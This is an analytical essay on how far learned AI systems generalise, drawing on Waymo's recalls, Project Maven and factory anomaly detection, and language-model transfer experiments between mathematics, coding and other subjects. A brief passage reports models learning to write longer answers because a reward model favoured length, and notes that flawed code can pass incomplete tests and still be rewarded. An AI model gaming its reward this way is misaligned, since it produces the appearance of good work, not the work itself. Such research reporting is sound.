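Most of Waymo's recalls have involved situations that make up a tiny share of its miles. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but the Austin school district documented 19 cases in which Waymo's cars did not. In one, the car stopped and then moved off while a student was still crossing. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the violations had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March 2026.

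On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, one of the five cities in *Safe, Routine, Ready*, and was swept into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software recognised the hazard and slowed down, but still let the car drive in. Waymo then changed its maps and kept cars away from places prone to flash floods during heavy rain while it worked on a full remedy.

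Errors at freeway roadworks were harder to fix. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones six times around Phoenix and seven times around San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo took its cars off freeways, worked on the problem and returned them in the summer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. California called the cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents.

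Waymo's cars also halted in traffic and caused gridlock during widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, IBTimes UK reports. Power cuts can disable traffic signals. In another case, a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the software for that situation on 6 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

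The engineers already knew about all of these situations. The recordings that Baniodeh and colleagues used included construction zones, road closures and emergency vehicles. If Waymo's commercial system learned from similar data, it failed in situations that its training data covered, but only thinly. These failures are compatible with the excellent crash record because such rare cases barely affect an average.

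The police slowdown also shows how people use knowledge from outside driving. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, remembers being confused by his first one after moving to California. He slowed down anyway, because it was obvious that he shouldn't pass a police car swerving across the lanes with its lights on. He knew this from general knowledge about the police, the kind that the vision-language model is supposed to supply. It is not public whether that model misread the scene or another part of the system overruled it.

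The immediate remedy for floods and freeways was to keep the cars away from them. This is sensible for safety, but it narrows the task without extending what the system can do.

### Tesla and driving without detailed maps

Tesla would be a useful comparison because its cars rely mainly on cameras and do not use the detailed city maps that Waymo prepares. A low crash rate for Tesla's cars across many cities would be good evidence that a learned driver can drive safely with less local preparation.

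IIHS notes that Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so outsiders can't work out how often those companies' driverless cars crash per mile. Most Teslas that drive themselves have a person supervising, who may prevent crashes by taking over or miss a danger through inattention, so their crash figures reflect the person and the software together. Jang's method compares types of crash and needs no mileage, but its comparison with human drivers stops in 2024, before Tesla had a robotaxi service. Tesla and its rival Zoox still operated on a smaller scale than Waymo in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

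### From driving to a thousand other tasks

Driving is good evidence that a learned system can generalise very well within one task. The same system handles streets, cities and traffic that it did not meet in training, with fewer injuries than human drivers cause. But Google's project, which began in 2009, took eleven years to produce a public driverless service, and six years later the cars still can't reliably recognise a closed freeway lane.

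The work was expensive too. El Español reports that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. If a thousand tasks each cost $16 billion, the total would be $16 trillion. Some attempts would also fail. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber and Cruise both ended their driverless programmes after crashes involving pedestrians, so Waymo's record shows only how a surviving programme performed.

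Most tasks should cost less to automate than driving. Waymo spends much of its money on cars and depots, which a program that drafts contracts doesn't need. Driving also requires very high reliability, since even average human drivers go about 265,000 miles between injury crashes on Waymo's baseline. A system that drafts letters could be useful even if one letter in a hundred had a serious mistake, provided somebody read them before they went out.

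However, driving is unusually well suited to machine learning, because it produces so much data and a simulator can replay a near miss thousands of times. A nurse's judgement about which patient to see first is harder to record and simulate, so the same effort might achieve much less on that task.

The effort needed to automate a thousand tasks therefore depends heavily on how much a system already knows when work on each one begins. If every task needs a project as large as Waymo's, developers will automate the few hundred most valuable and leave the rest for a long time. If a foundation model can do most of a new task using what it learned elsewhere, the remaining work might take weeks. Waymo's use of Gemini is a small step in that direction, but the company built most of its driving ability from driving data, so we can't judge from its record how far general knowledge alone would have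 got.

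## The record of military and industrial monitoring

Developers of military surveillance and industrial monitoring systems have enormous streams of images or sensor readings but few examples of what they want to detect. A drone may film for hours before anything of interest appears, and a pump may run for years before a bearing fails. Ordinary driving, by contrast, gives a learned system a usable example of what to do almost every second. Somebody also has to label the surveillance and monitoring examples by marking what each one contains. Conditions keep changing too, because drones move to new terrain and factories replace their lamps and machines.

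Monitoring is easier than driving in that the program can raise an alarm and leave the decision to a person, so it can be useful even if it makes many mistakes.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a program checks one million readings, of which 100 come from real faults. It flags 99% of the faults (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 99% of the normal readings (its specificity). It then catches 99 faults but also raises 9,999 false alarms from the 999,900 normal readings, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

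Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of the readings correctly, while the program that finds 99 of the 100 faults classifies only 99% correctly.

For half of the alarms to be real, specificity would have to rise to about 99.99%. When events are rare, a small change in conditions can also add many false alarms. If new lighting reduced specificity from 99% to 95%, false alarms would rise from 9,999 to 49,995, even if the program still found every fault it found before.

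A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a person with the same sensitivity and specificity as the program reviewed every alarm, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes that the person and the program make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since both may mistake the same shadow for a crack. The person would also have to review about 10,000 alarms, although that is far less work than reviewing a million readings.

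### From drone video to Maven Smart System

Project Maven is the US military's best-known attempt to automate this kind of search. The Defense Department approved it in April 2017, when analysts could not keep up with the video coming from drones. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that in one case, five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a great deal. Much of what is public about the project comes from a book by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter.

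Maven began with computer vision, the branch of AI that picks out objects in images. Labellers mark the vehicles, buildings and people in a large set of pictures, and a network learns to label new ones. A single recogniser might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Accurate labels were hard to get, and Manson told The Wire China that the first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images.

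The first field trials took place in December 2017. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time a few days into a trial in the Middle East, and around 80% of the time just over a week in, after several updates. The team had trained it on thousands of hours of video from the region, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and some unfamiliar animals.

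*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), also based on Manson's book, gives a less favourable account of the early work in Somalia. Special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. The two accounts may describe different deployments, and the more favourable one came from the officials running the project.

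Maven then grew from a set of recognisers into Maven Smart System, a digital map built by the software company Palantir that combines drone video with satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020 and used it to help Ukraine from 2022. All the US armed services now use it, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

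This growth is weak evidence that the recognisers are accurate, because many users may want the map and the combined data more than the automatic detections. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. This shows that people have found new uses for a data platform, not that a network trained to detect trucks has learned to draw up a budget.

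### How accurate the recognisers are

The most informative published comparison with human analysts comes from a test that the 18th Airborne Corps described in October 2021. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI for targeting, presented the results at a conference, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported them. AI alone scored 44% and analysts alone about 85%. When the AI showed the analysts where to look, they scored above 95%, and the work took about one hour instead of more than five.

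A recogniser much worse than a person can therefore still improve the person's work. Instead of searching 700 square kilometres of imagery, an analyst can go straight to the places the software has flagged and reject the mistakes. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from an official's spoken summary of one test, and he did not define the measure precisely or describe the images. In other tests, Maven scored about 60% and the corps's analysts scored 84%.

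Accuracy has fallen sharply when the military moved a recogniser to unfamiliar conditions. The table gives the published figures.

| Recogniser and conditions | Reported accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, first days of a Middle East trial, 2017 | about 60% | Government Executive |
| The same trial after about a week of updates | about 80% | Government Executive |
| Maven in Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
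| Maven moved to the Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Maven in Ukraine before retraining, 2022 | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Experimental Air Force program, new sensor and angle, 2021 | about 25% | *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the measures and objects differ and none of the sources describes a test set. But the drops are so large that differences in measurement are unlikely to explain them all. In the Philippines, the objects were different and the background was mostly green jungle instead of yellow desert. In Ukraine, the recognisers failed on snow and on tanks, and they could not distinguish intact tanks from ones that had lost their turrets.

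All of this changed at once in Ukraine, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the loss was due to snow. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a clearer effect of weather but gives no number. Soldiers noticed that a recogniser still worked but performed worse as the weather changed, and developers adjusted it to handle a wider range of conditions. At sea, a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking.

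Detection scores began to recover after retraining. The military gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and its contractors trained the recognisers on them, sometimes overnight. But long after the system reached Ukraine, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of 700 square kilometres would produce 7,000 false detections.

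The Air Force program's overconfidence may be more worrying than its low accuracy. Developers had trained it on images of a single missile taken from an oblique angle, then tested it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence in its answers. Sending uncertain cases to a person is a sensible safeguard, but it works only if the program's confidence falls when conditions change.

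Outsiders can't check how accurate Maven's detections are in combat. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the number of US strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still classified. Shabibi also found no evidence that introducing Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, but civilian harm is a poor measure of how well Maven recognises objects, because it also depends on how many strikes commanders order and how much risk they accept.

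### Opponents who change their appearance

Snow makes vehicles harder to recognise, but it doesn't change in response to the recogniser, so developers can collect snowy images, retrain the recogniser and expect the next winter to look much like the last. An opponent who knows about the recogniser can look for whatever change it handles worst, then make a different change after the developers retrain it.

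The same recogniser can have very different error rates in different conditions. Suppose vehicles have 20 equally common appearances, and a recogniser identifies 19 of them perfectly but always misses the other. Its error rate is 5%. If a change in the weather made the missed appearance twice as common, the error rate would rise to 10%. If an opponent gave every vehicle that appearance, it would rise to 100%.

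The opponent also limits what developers can learn in advance. Companies can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every angle, but pictures of another country's missiles are much harder to get. Developers can fill the gaps with artificial images, although these include only the changes they thought of. Without real images, the domain-adaptation bound offers no guarantee either.

Opponents are limited in how far they can mislead a recogniser, because changing the appearance of every vehicle takes time and money, and a change that matters in a photograph may not matter to radar. A system that combines many kinds of sensor is probably harder to mislead than a single camera. Still, a high score on old images is weak evidence that a recogniser will do well against an opponent who has had a year to respond to it.

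### Inspecting products without examples of defects

Defects in factory products are rare, and a new one may look unlike any previous one, though nobody is trying to disguise it. Anomaly detection systems therefore learn only what normal products look like. In one common version, a network learns to reconstruct images of good products. It reconstructs normal surfaces accurately and scratches badly, so a large difference between the original image and the reconstruction suggests a defect. The factory chooses how large the difference must be to trigger an alarm.

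The standard benchmark for industrial defect detection is MVTec AD, from the German machine-vision company MVTec. It has 15 categories, ten of objects and five of textures, with 3,629 training images and 1,725 test images. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2022) explains that the training images contain no defects and that researchers train a separate model for each category. A good result on all 15 is therefore evidence only that the method generalises across categories.

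The images are also unusually tidy, with each product aligned in a controlled setting. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) kept the products and defects but replaced the plain backgrounds with random textures. Popular methods lost between 1.7 and 16 percentage points, and in some cases their ranking changed. Picking out the relevant part of the image first, then looking for defects only there, reduced the loss.

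MVTec AD 2 is a harder benchmark that includes changes in conditions. It has eight scenarios, including transparent vials and reflective sheet metal, each photographed under at least four kinds of lighting. Its main score measures how much of each defect a method marks while wrongly marking no more than 5% of normal pixels. According to *SuperAD* (2025), leading methods score below 30% on cans and rice. One of them, MSFlow, scored 51.1% lower on a test set with mixed lighting than on the standard test set.

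Other results suggest that the loss in performance depends on both the lighting and the task. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tests a method that summarises the normal parts of an image in a chosen number of "prototypes". The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the method's scores under two changed conditions and its scores under regular lighting. The image score measures how well the method separates defective products from good ones, and the location score measures how well it finds the defect.

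| Change in lighting | Image score, one prototype | Image score, six prototypes | Location score, one prototype | Location score, six prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposed | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| "Shift 1" | −5.1 | −1.7 | −4.3 | −9.3 |

Overexposure had little effect. In the other condition, the version with six prototypes retained more of its ability to separate good products from bad, but much less of its ability to locate the defect. It might therefore suit a factory that only discards faulty products better than one that repairs them. These results come from one training run of each version, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

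A factory can't predict how many false alarms to expect from a benchmark score alone, even an excellent one. The image score used here is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen image of a defective product as more abnormal than a randomly chosen image of a good one. This score stays the same whether one product in two is defective or one in 10,000, but the number of false alarms per real defect rises as defects become rarer.

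### Diagnosing faults in machines

The same approach works on vibration, temperature or electric current. A program learns the normal readings of a pump and raises an alarm when they change. Fault diagnosis also identifies the cause, such as a damaged bearing or a misaligned shaft, and usually requires labelled examples of each fault. Working machines seldom fail, so researchers often damage bearings deliberately on a laboratory rig and record how they vibrate.

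Researchers usually cut each of these recordings into thousands of short segments. If they shuffle the segments before choosing which to use for testing, the network may train on one segment from a damaged bearing and be tested on another recorded a second later. It could score very high by learning that bearing's vibration, without learning what similar damage has in common across bearings.

A better test keeps whole machines out of the training data, much like testing a driving system in a new city. This is closer to what a factory needs, since the next failure will probably happen in a machine whose failures nobody has recorded. A shuffled test shows only how well a model generalises to new segments from machines already in its training data, even if the test uses millions of segments.

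More recordings from one machine do not always help a program monitor another. A large pump may normally vibrate at a level that would mean serious damage in a small one, so the program needs to be told which pump it is monitoring or given some recordings of that pump in good condition.

### Models trained on many kinds of signal

A time series is a sequence of readings over time, such as a pump's temperature every minute. Developers used to train a separate forecasting model for each kind of series. Time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, instead learn from a large collection of series from many fields. An engineer can give one of these models recent readings from an unfamiliar machine and get a forecast without training it further. A reading far from the forecast can trigger an alarm.

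This would be a step towards system generality. It would also be useful in practice, because a newly installed machine has almost no past readings, and a model that needs a year of them can't protect the machine in its first year.

A high average forecasting score is only indirect evidence that a model can detect faults. If a bearing wears out gradually, a flexible model may forecast each small increase in vibration correctly and never raise an alarm. A harmless change, such as an operator speeding up the machine, may be hard to forecast and trigger a false alarm. Vibration data can also be very different from daily sales or hourly electricity use, because the sensors can take thousands of readings a second. The relevant test is whether a model can find real faults in machines it was not trained on, at a rate of false alarms that staff can handle.

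### What carries over to a new site

Military imagery and industrial monitoring are strong evidence that the same learning methods work on different tasks. Networks that learn from labelled pictures can detect both trucks and cats, and networks that learn what is normal can inspect vials, cans and rice. But the two fields overlap more than their names suggest, because finding a vehicle in a satellite image and finding a scratch on a sheet of metal both involve recognising patterns in pictures. Their successes therefore add less variety to the evidence on whether these methods extend to nearly any human task.

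Developers reuse much less of the trained systems. MVTec's benchmark requires a new model for each product, and the Pentagon's contractors retrained their recognisers for Ukraine. Of more than 1,500 algorithms available in 2021 and 2022, the military kept only about two dozen for use there. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle of development and testing that repeats because conditions and needs keep changing.

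Retuning can be quick, at least when new examples are easy to get and people can check the results. Maven's team updated its first recogniser six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. But a lot of data is not always enough to make a recogniser accurate. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships. Its software can now sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson says it is still less accurate than anyone would want.

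Manson says that language models in Maven speed up the steps around target recognition but don't find the targets in images. A general model can therefore take over some of the reading and sorting without first learning to recognise tanks in snow.

The change goes further in product inspection, where some methods, including SuperAD, need no training on the product. They start with a network that has already learned to describe images in general, store its descriptions of some good examples, and flag any part of a new image that resembles none of them. Setting up a new production line then requires a set of photographs instead of a training run, although somebody still has to choose good examples and decide how many false alarms to accept.

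## Experiments that train on some tasks and test on others

If an inspection method can flag a scratched vial without training on vials, it is using something its network learned from other training. Researchers can measure this kind of transfer by training a model on one task and testing it on another.

### How to measure transfer

Suppose researchers want to know whether practising mathematics makes a model better at coding. They would:

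1. Measure the model's coding score.
2. Train one copy of it on mathematics and nothing else.
3. Train a second copy for just as long on the same problems, but reward it for setting out its answers neatly, whether they are right or wrong.
4. Measure both copies' coding scores.

The second copy is the control. If the original model scores 50 on coding, the control 65 and the copy trained on mathematics 70, then learning mathematics added 5 points and learning to present answers properly added the other 15. A third copy trained directly on coding would help in judging the size of that gain, since 5 points means more if direct training adds 8 than if it adds 40.

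These experiments provide the most direct evidence on transfer because the researchers know what changed. Epoch AI's statistics could reflect either a shared ability or developers working on many skills at once, and in Waymo's new cities the system, the maps and the engineers' experience all changed together. The main weakness of the language-model experiments below is that their controlled comparisons used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far larger and may transfer more or less.

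### Mathematics training and coding scores

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model that had only been pretrained. They trained separate copies with reinforcement learning, each on about 5,000 prompts.

One copy of the model was trained on competition mathematics and was rewarded when its final answer was correct. Another was trained on questions from the web, mostly about science and engineering, with some about business, economics and history. A third was trained on chat requests, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. These have no correct answer, so a reward model (a separate network trained on people's preferences between answers) scored the replies.

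The table shows percentage scores on tests of mathematics (MATH500), coding (HumanEval and MBPP), graduate-level science (GPQA) and conversation (AlpacaEval).

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Web questions | 77.6 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

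Mathematics training raised the HumanEval score by 24.4 points, three times the gain on MATH500, although the training prompts contained almost no programming. The HumanEval gain is probably not due to chance, because when Yin and colleagues repeated one of their other runs with a different random seed, scores changed by at most 2.1 points on every test except GPQA.

Transfer to other subjects was uneven. The science score did not change, and the conversation score rose less than half as much as it did with chat training.

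The coding gain is weaker support for the shared-ability hypothesis than it first appears, because web and chat training raised HumanEval scores by almost the same amount. Whatever the copies learned was therefore probably not specific to mathematics. The chat result is a weaker test of transfer to coding, because about a quarter of the chat prompts were about technology and computing. But only 4.4% were about mathematics, and the chat copy nearly matched the mathematics copy on MATH500.

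Chat training doesn't always work this well. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent found that models trained only on general requests rarely began to reason step by step. Instead, they often wrote longer answers, because the reward model gave longer answers higher rewards. The team therefore mixed about 36,000 general prompts with 304,000 on mathematics and science. This is compatible with the finding of Yin and colleagues, who measured scores rather than visible reasoning. A model can get better at answering without writing out more of its reasoning.

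### Losing one skill while learning another

Training can also damage skills it doesn't cover. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, found a large loss of such skills when they used GRPO to train GLM4-9B, a model that already followed instructions, on mathematics. GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely.

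They then tested the model on ToolAlpaca, where a model reads a description of a software tool and a user's request, then writes the correct command. Its score fell from 42.5 to 27.5. Training directly on tool use with the same method had raised the score to 65.7.

However, the mathematics training also lowered the model's mathematics score, from 66.5 to 59.4. The training therefore failed, and the 15-point loss is poor evidence about how learning mathematics affects tool use.

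The runs that did improve mathematics are more informative. With three newer variants of GRPO, GLM4-9B gained 4.8 to 5.9 points in mathematics and 3.2 to 5.0 in coding, but lost 1.1 to 4.8 in tool use. Another model, Qwen3-8B, lost 3.1 to 3.6 points in tool use with the same variants. Negative transfer from mathematics to tool use therefore seems real but fairly small.

The loss in tool use also seems to be avoidable. Yang and colleagues tried two other training methods. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones. GCPO, their own method, also blocks changes in the directions to which each layer of the network responds most strongly. Both methods improved mathematics without reducing tool use in either model. This suggests that the losses came from overwriting parameters that tool use relied on, rather than from a deep conflict between the two skills.

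The order of training matters too. When Yin and colleagues then trained their chat copy on mathematics, its conversation score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Developers can reduce such losses by mixing old kinds of training with new ones, but they have to know which skills they want to protect.

A model can become better at using a tool if its mathematics training includes one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python programs. On three tests that included science and other subjects, it averaged 53.2, against 44.7 for the ordinary assistant version of the model without the tool. The two versions had different training histories, so the difference may not come only from the training with Python. The tests also used the same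 tool as the training, whereas ToolAlpaca requires commands for whatever tool the prompt describes.

### Why mathematics may help coding more than coding helps mathematics

If two tasks drew on one ability, training on either should help the other about equally. In two controlled experiments it did not.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on coding and one on questions that require knowledge of other subjects. Training on mathematics improved coding performance more, and more consistently, than training on coding improved mathematics performance.

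*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a different task, picking the best of several attempted solutions to a problem. The table shows how many points training added to the model's accuracy, compared with the same model given only instructions.

| Test | After training on mathematics | After training on coding |
|---|---|---|
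| Mathematics: AIME 2024 | +16.3 | +8.3 |
| Mathematics: AIME 2025 | +15.8 | +6.3 |
| Mathematics: HMMT 2025 | +9.6 | −0.4 |
| Coding: LiveCodeBench | +1.7 | +2.1 |

Training on mathematics improved coding scores about four-fifths as much as training on coding did. Coding training improved scores on the mathematics tests at most half as much as mathematics training did. The four-fifths figure could easily be far off, because the gains in coding scores were so small.

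Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning is more fundamental and that coding builds on it. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the cause is the quality of the reward. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, but a program with a bug can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be rewarded. If this is the reason, training on coding would generalise better with better tests, and we could learn little from the asymmetry about how the two skills are related.

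Results from models released by other developers also make the asymmetry less certain. Hu and colleagues found that those trained only on coding gained 15.4 points in mathematics and 9.5 in coding. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the models differed in their starting points, data and training methods, but the gap is in the opposite direction and isn't small.

### Copying solutions or practising

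How a model is trained on mathematics affects what else about it changes. It can learn to reproduce written solutions (supervised fine-tuning), or write its own and receive only a score for each (reinforcement learning).

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base. The supervised training used solutions that a larger model wrote, limited to those with correct answers. The table shows average scores.

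| Tests | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, coding, planning and medicine (4 tests) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| The same without planning (3 tests) | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and everyday knowledge (4 tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 as the second average for reinforcement learning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

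Both copies improved greatly in mathematics, but only the one trained by reinforcement learning improved across the other groups of tests. Almost all of the supervised copy's gain outside mathematics came from the planning test. Its coding score fell from 29.7 to 21.9, while the other copy's rose to 40.6.

Huan and colleagues plausibly suggest that reinforcement learning changes the model less because it adjusts answers the model already tends to give. Supervised training, in their account, pushes the model towards another author's way of writing everywhere, even where that makes no sense. When they asked for a resignation email, the copy trained this way filled its reply with "wait" and "alternatively", words better suited to checking a proof.

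This experiment can't show that supervised training itself caused the harm, because the larger model's solutions contained both the mathematics and an unfamiliar style. A better comparison would train one copy on its own correct solutions. If that copy kept its other skills, the harm would have come from imitating a different model.

The supervised copy may also have lost less ability than its scores suggest. After Yin and colleagues trained a copy of their model on 5,000 written mathematics solutions, its GPQA score fell from 43.4 to 10.1. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. A score this far below that suggests that the copy often failed to give an answer the marking program could read. The researchers would have to read its replies to find out how well it could still answer science questions.

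### Transfer to law, medicine and finance

If the shared-ability hypothesis is right, training a model on mathematics should also raise its law scores. Hu and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing 18 released models with the versions their developers had started from, on 16 tests covering mathematics, coding, law, medicine, finance and checking facts against tables.

Across 18 models, reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects each model was trained on and lowered them by an average of 3.2 points in other subjects. Three models lost more than 23 points each outside their training subjects, more than enough to account for the whole average fall, while one gained 24. Eight of the 18 got worse in the subjects they were trained on, so they are of little use for measuring the effects of learning.

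Models trained on mathematics, coding or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in coding, but lost 0.3 points on the tests of law, medicine, finance and fact-checking.

The controlled experiment gave much the same result. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 across everything else, although it improved at coding. The copy trained on knowledge questions got worse at those and better at mathematics. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that open-ended reasoning includes the skills mathematics needs, but their training might have taught knowledge poorly. When they trained a small Llama model from Meta on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 elsewhere.

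This favours the view that skills are separate, at least where a task depends on specific knowledge, such as the rules of evidence, that learning algebra doesn't provide. But some of the law and medicine scores are too low to trust as measures of knowledge. One finance model scored 1.3% on a set of medical questions, and the model it was built from scored 3.3%. The answers to those questions are yes, no or maybe, so random guessing would score about 33%.

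### Whether the model could already code

Pretraining text includes many programs, so the 24-point gain might have come from mathematics training bringing out coding skill the model already had. This is the most serious objection to treating the gain as transfer, and much of the evidence supports it.

The table compares coding scores before and after mathematics training. A "base" model has only been pretrained, while an "instruct" model has also been trained to follow instructions.

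| Starting model | Type | Coding test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | base | HumanEval | 58.5 | 82.9 | Yin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | base | HumanEval | 32.9 | 87.2 | Yin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | base | LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | Huan and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | instruct | HumanEval | 54.9 | 56.7 | Yin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | instruct | HumanEval+ | 73.6 | 76.8 | Yang and colleagues |
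| GLM4-9B | instruct | HumanEval+ | 76.6 | 81.6 | Yang and colleagues |

The last two rows use GSPO, the GRPO variant that raised coding scores the most. The three base models gained between 11 and 54 points, and the three instruct models gained between 2 and 5. If training on mathematics improved coding ability, the instruct models should have benefited too. They might have had less room to improve, but Llama-3.2-3B started with a lower score than Qwen3-4B and still gained only 1.8 points, or three more problems out of 164.

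The base models' scores before training are also suspicious. The model with 8 billion parameters scored much lower than the one with 4 billion, though it is unlikely to have known less about programming. On MBPP, the larger model often wrote out the symbols for a line break instead of starting a new line. When Yin and colleagues corrected this automatically, its score rose from 9.8 to 43.1 without any training.

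During mathematics training, the smaller model's HumanEval score fell to 7.3 after one pass through the problems, then reached 81.1 after five. The model is unlikely to have forgotten how to program and relearned it from competition mathematics that quickly. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each copy learned the expected format. A copy trained for chat on only about 1,000 prompts also reached 83.5. That is very little practice for learning to code, though it might be enough for learning how to answer.

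The mathematics gains are harder to explain this way. Yin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers on MATH500 by type of error and found that mathematics training reduced reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6%, while format errors were rare throughout. Mathematics training therefore improved more than the format of mathematics answers. They did not do the same analysis for coding errors.

RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, had a small Llama model solve school mathematics problems in several different ways, then trained it on those solutions just before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning worked better than it did without this step, often more so when the training data included more ways to solve each problem. They also report gains in coding and in reasoning about stories. This fits earlier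 work, which they cite, arguing that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviours a model already has. Whether reinforcement learning can also lead to discoveries that the original model could never have reached is a separate question.

Several controls could separate teaching a skill from bringing it out:

- **Examples in the prompt.** Show the base model a few correctly formatted programs before measuring its first score. If it then scores 80, there was hardly any transfer to explain.
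- **An uninformative reward.** Train a copy with rewards for format alone, or with random ones. Any extra gain from correct mathematics must then come from the mathematics.
- **Many attempts.** Let the base model try each coding problem 32 times. If it solves nearly every problem at least once that the trained copy solves, training has mainly made it more reliable.
- **Pretraining without code.** Pretrain a model on text with all programs removed, then give it the mathematics training and a manual for a simple programming language. If it learns the language better than a copy without the mathematics training, it can't be recalling old programs.

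The last would be the most convincing and the most expensive. Yin and colleagues included neither kind of uninformative reward, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the 24 points was transfer.

Bringing out hidden skills would still be useful to developers, because if a few thousand prompts in one subject can improve a model's answers in many others, developers don't need a separate project for each task. But this works only for skills the model has already learned in pretraining, and it is more likely to have learned programming than plumbing.

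### How much data pretraining saves

Pretraining is itself a form of transfer, and researchers have measured how much task data it can replace. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on English text and then on Python programs, and others of the same sizes on Python alone. They asked how much extra Python the second group would need to match the first. For their models, the answer was roughly:

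extra data = 19,000 × (Python data)^0.18 × (parameters)^0.38

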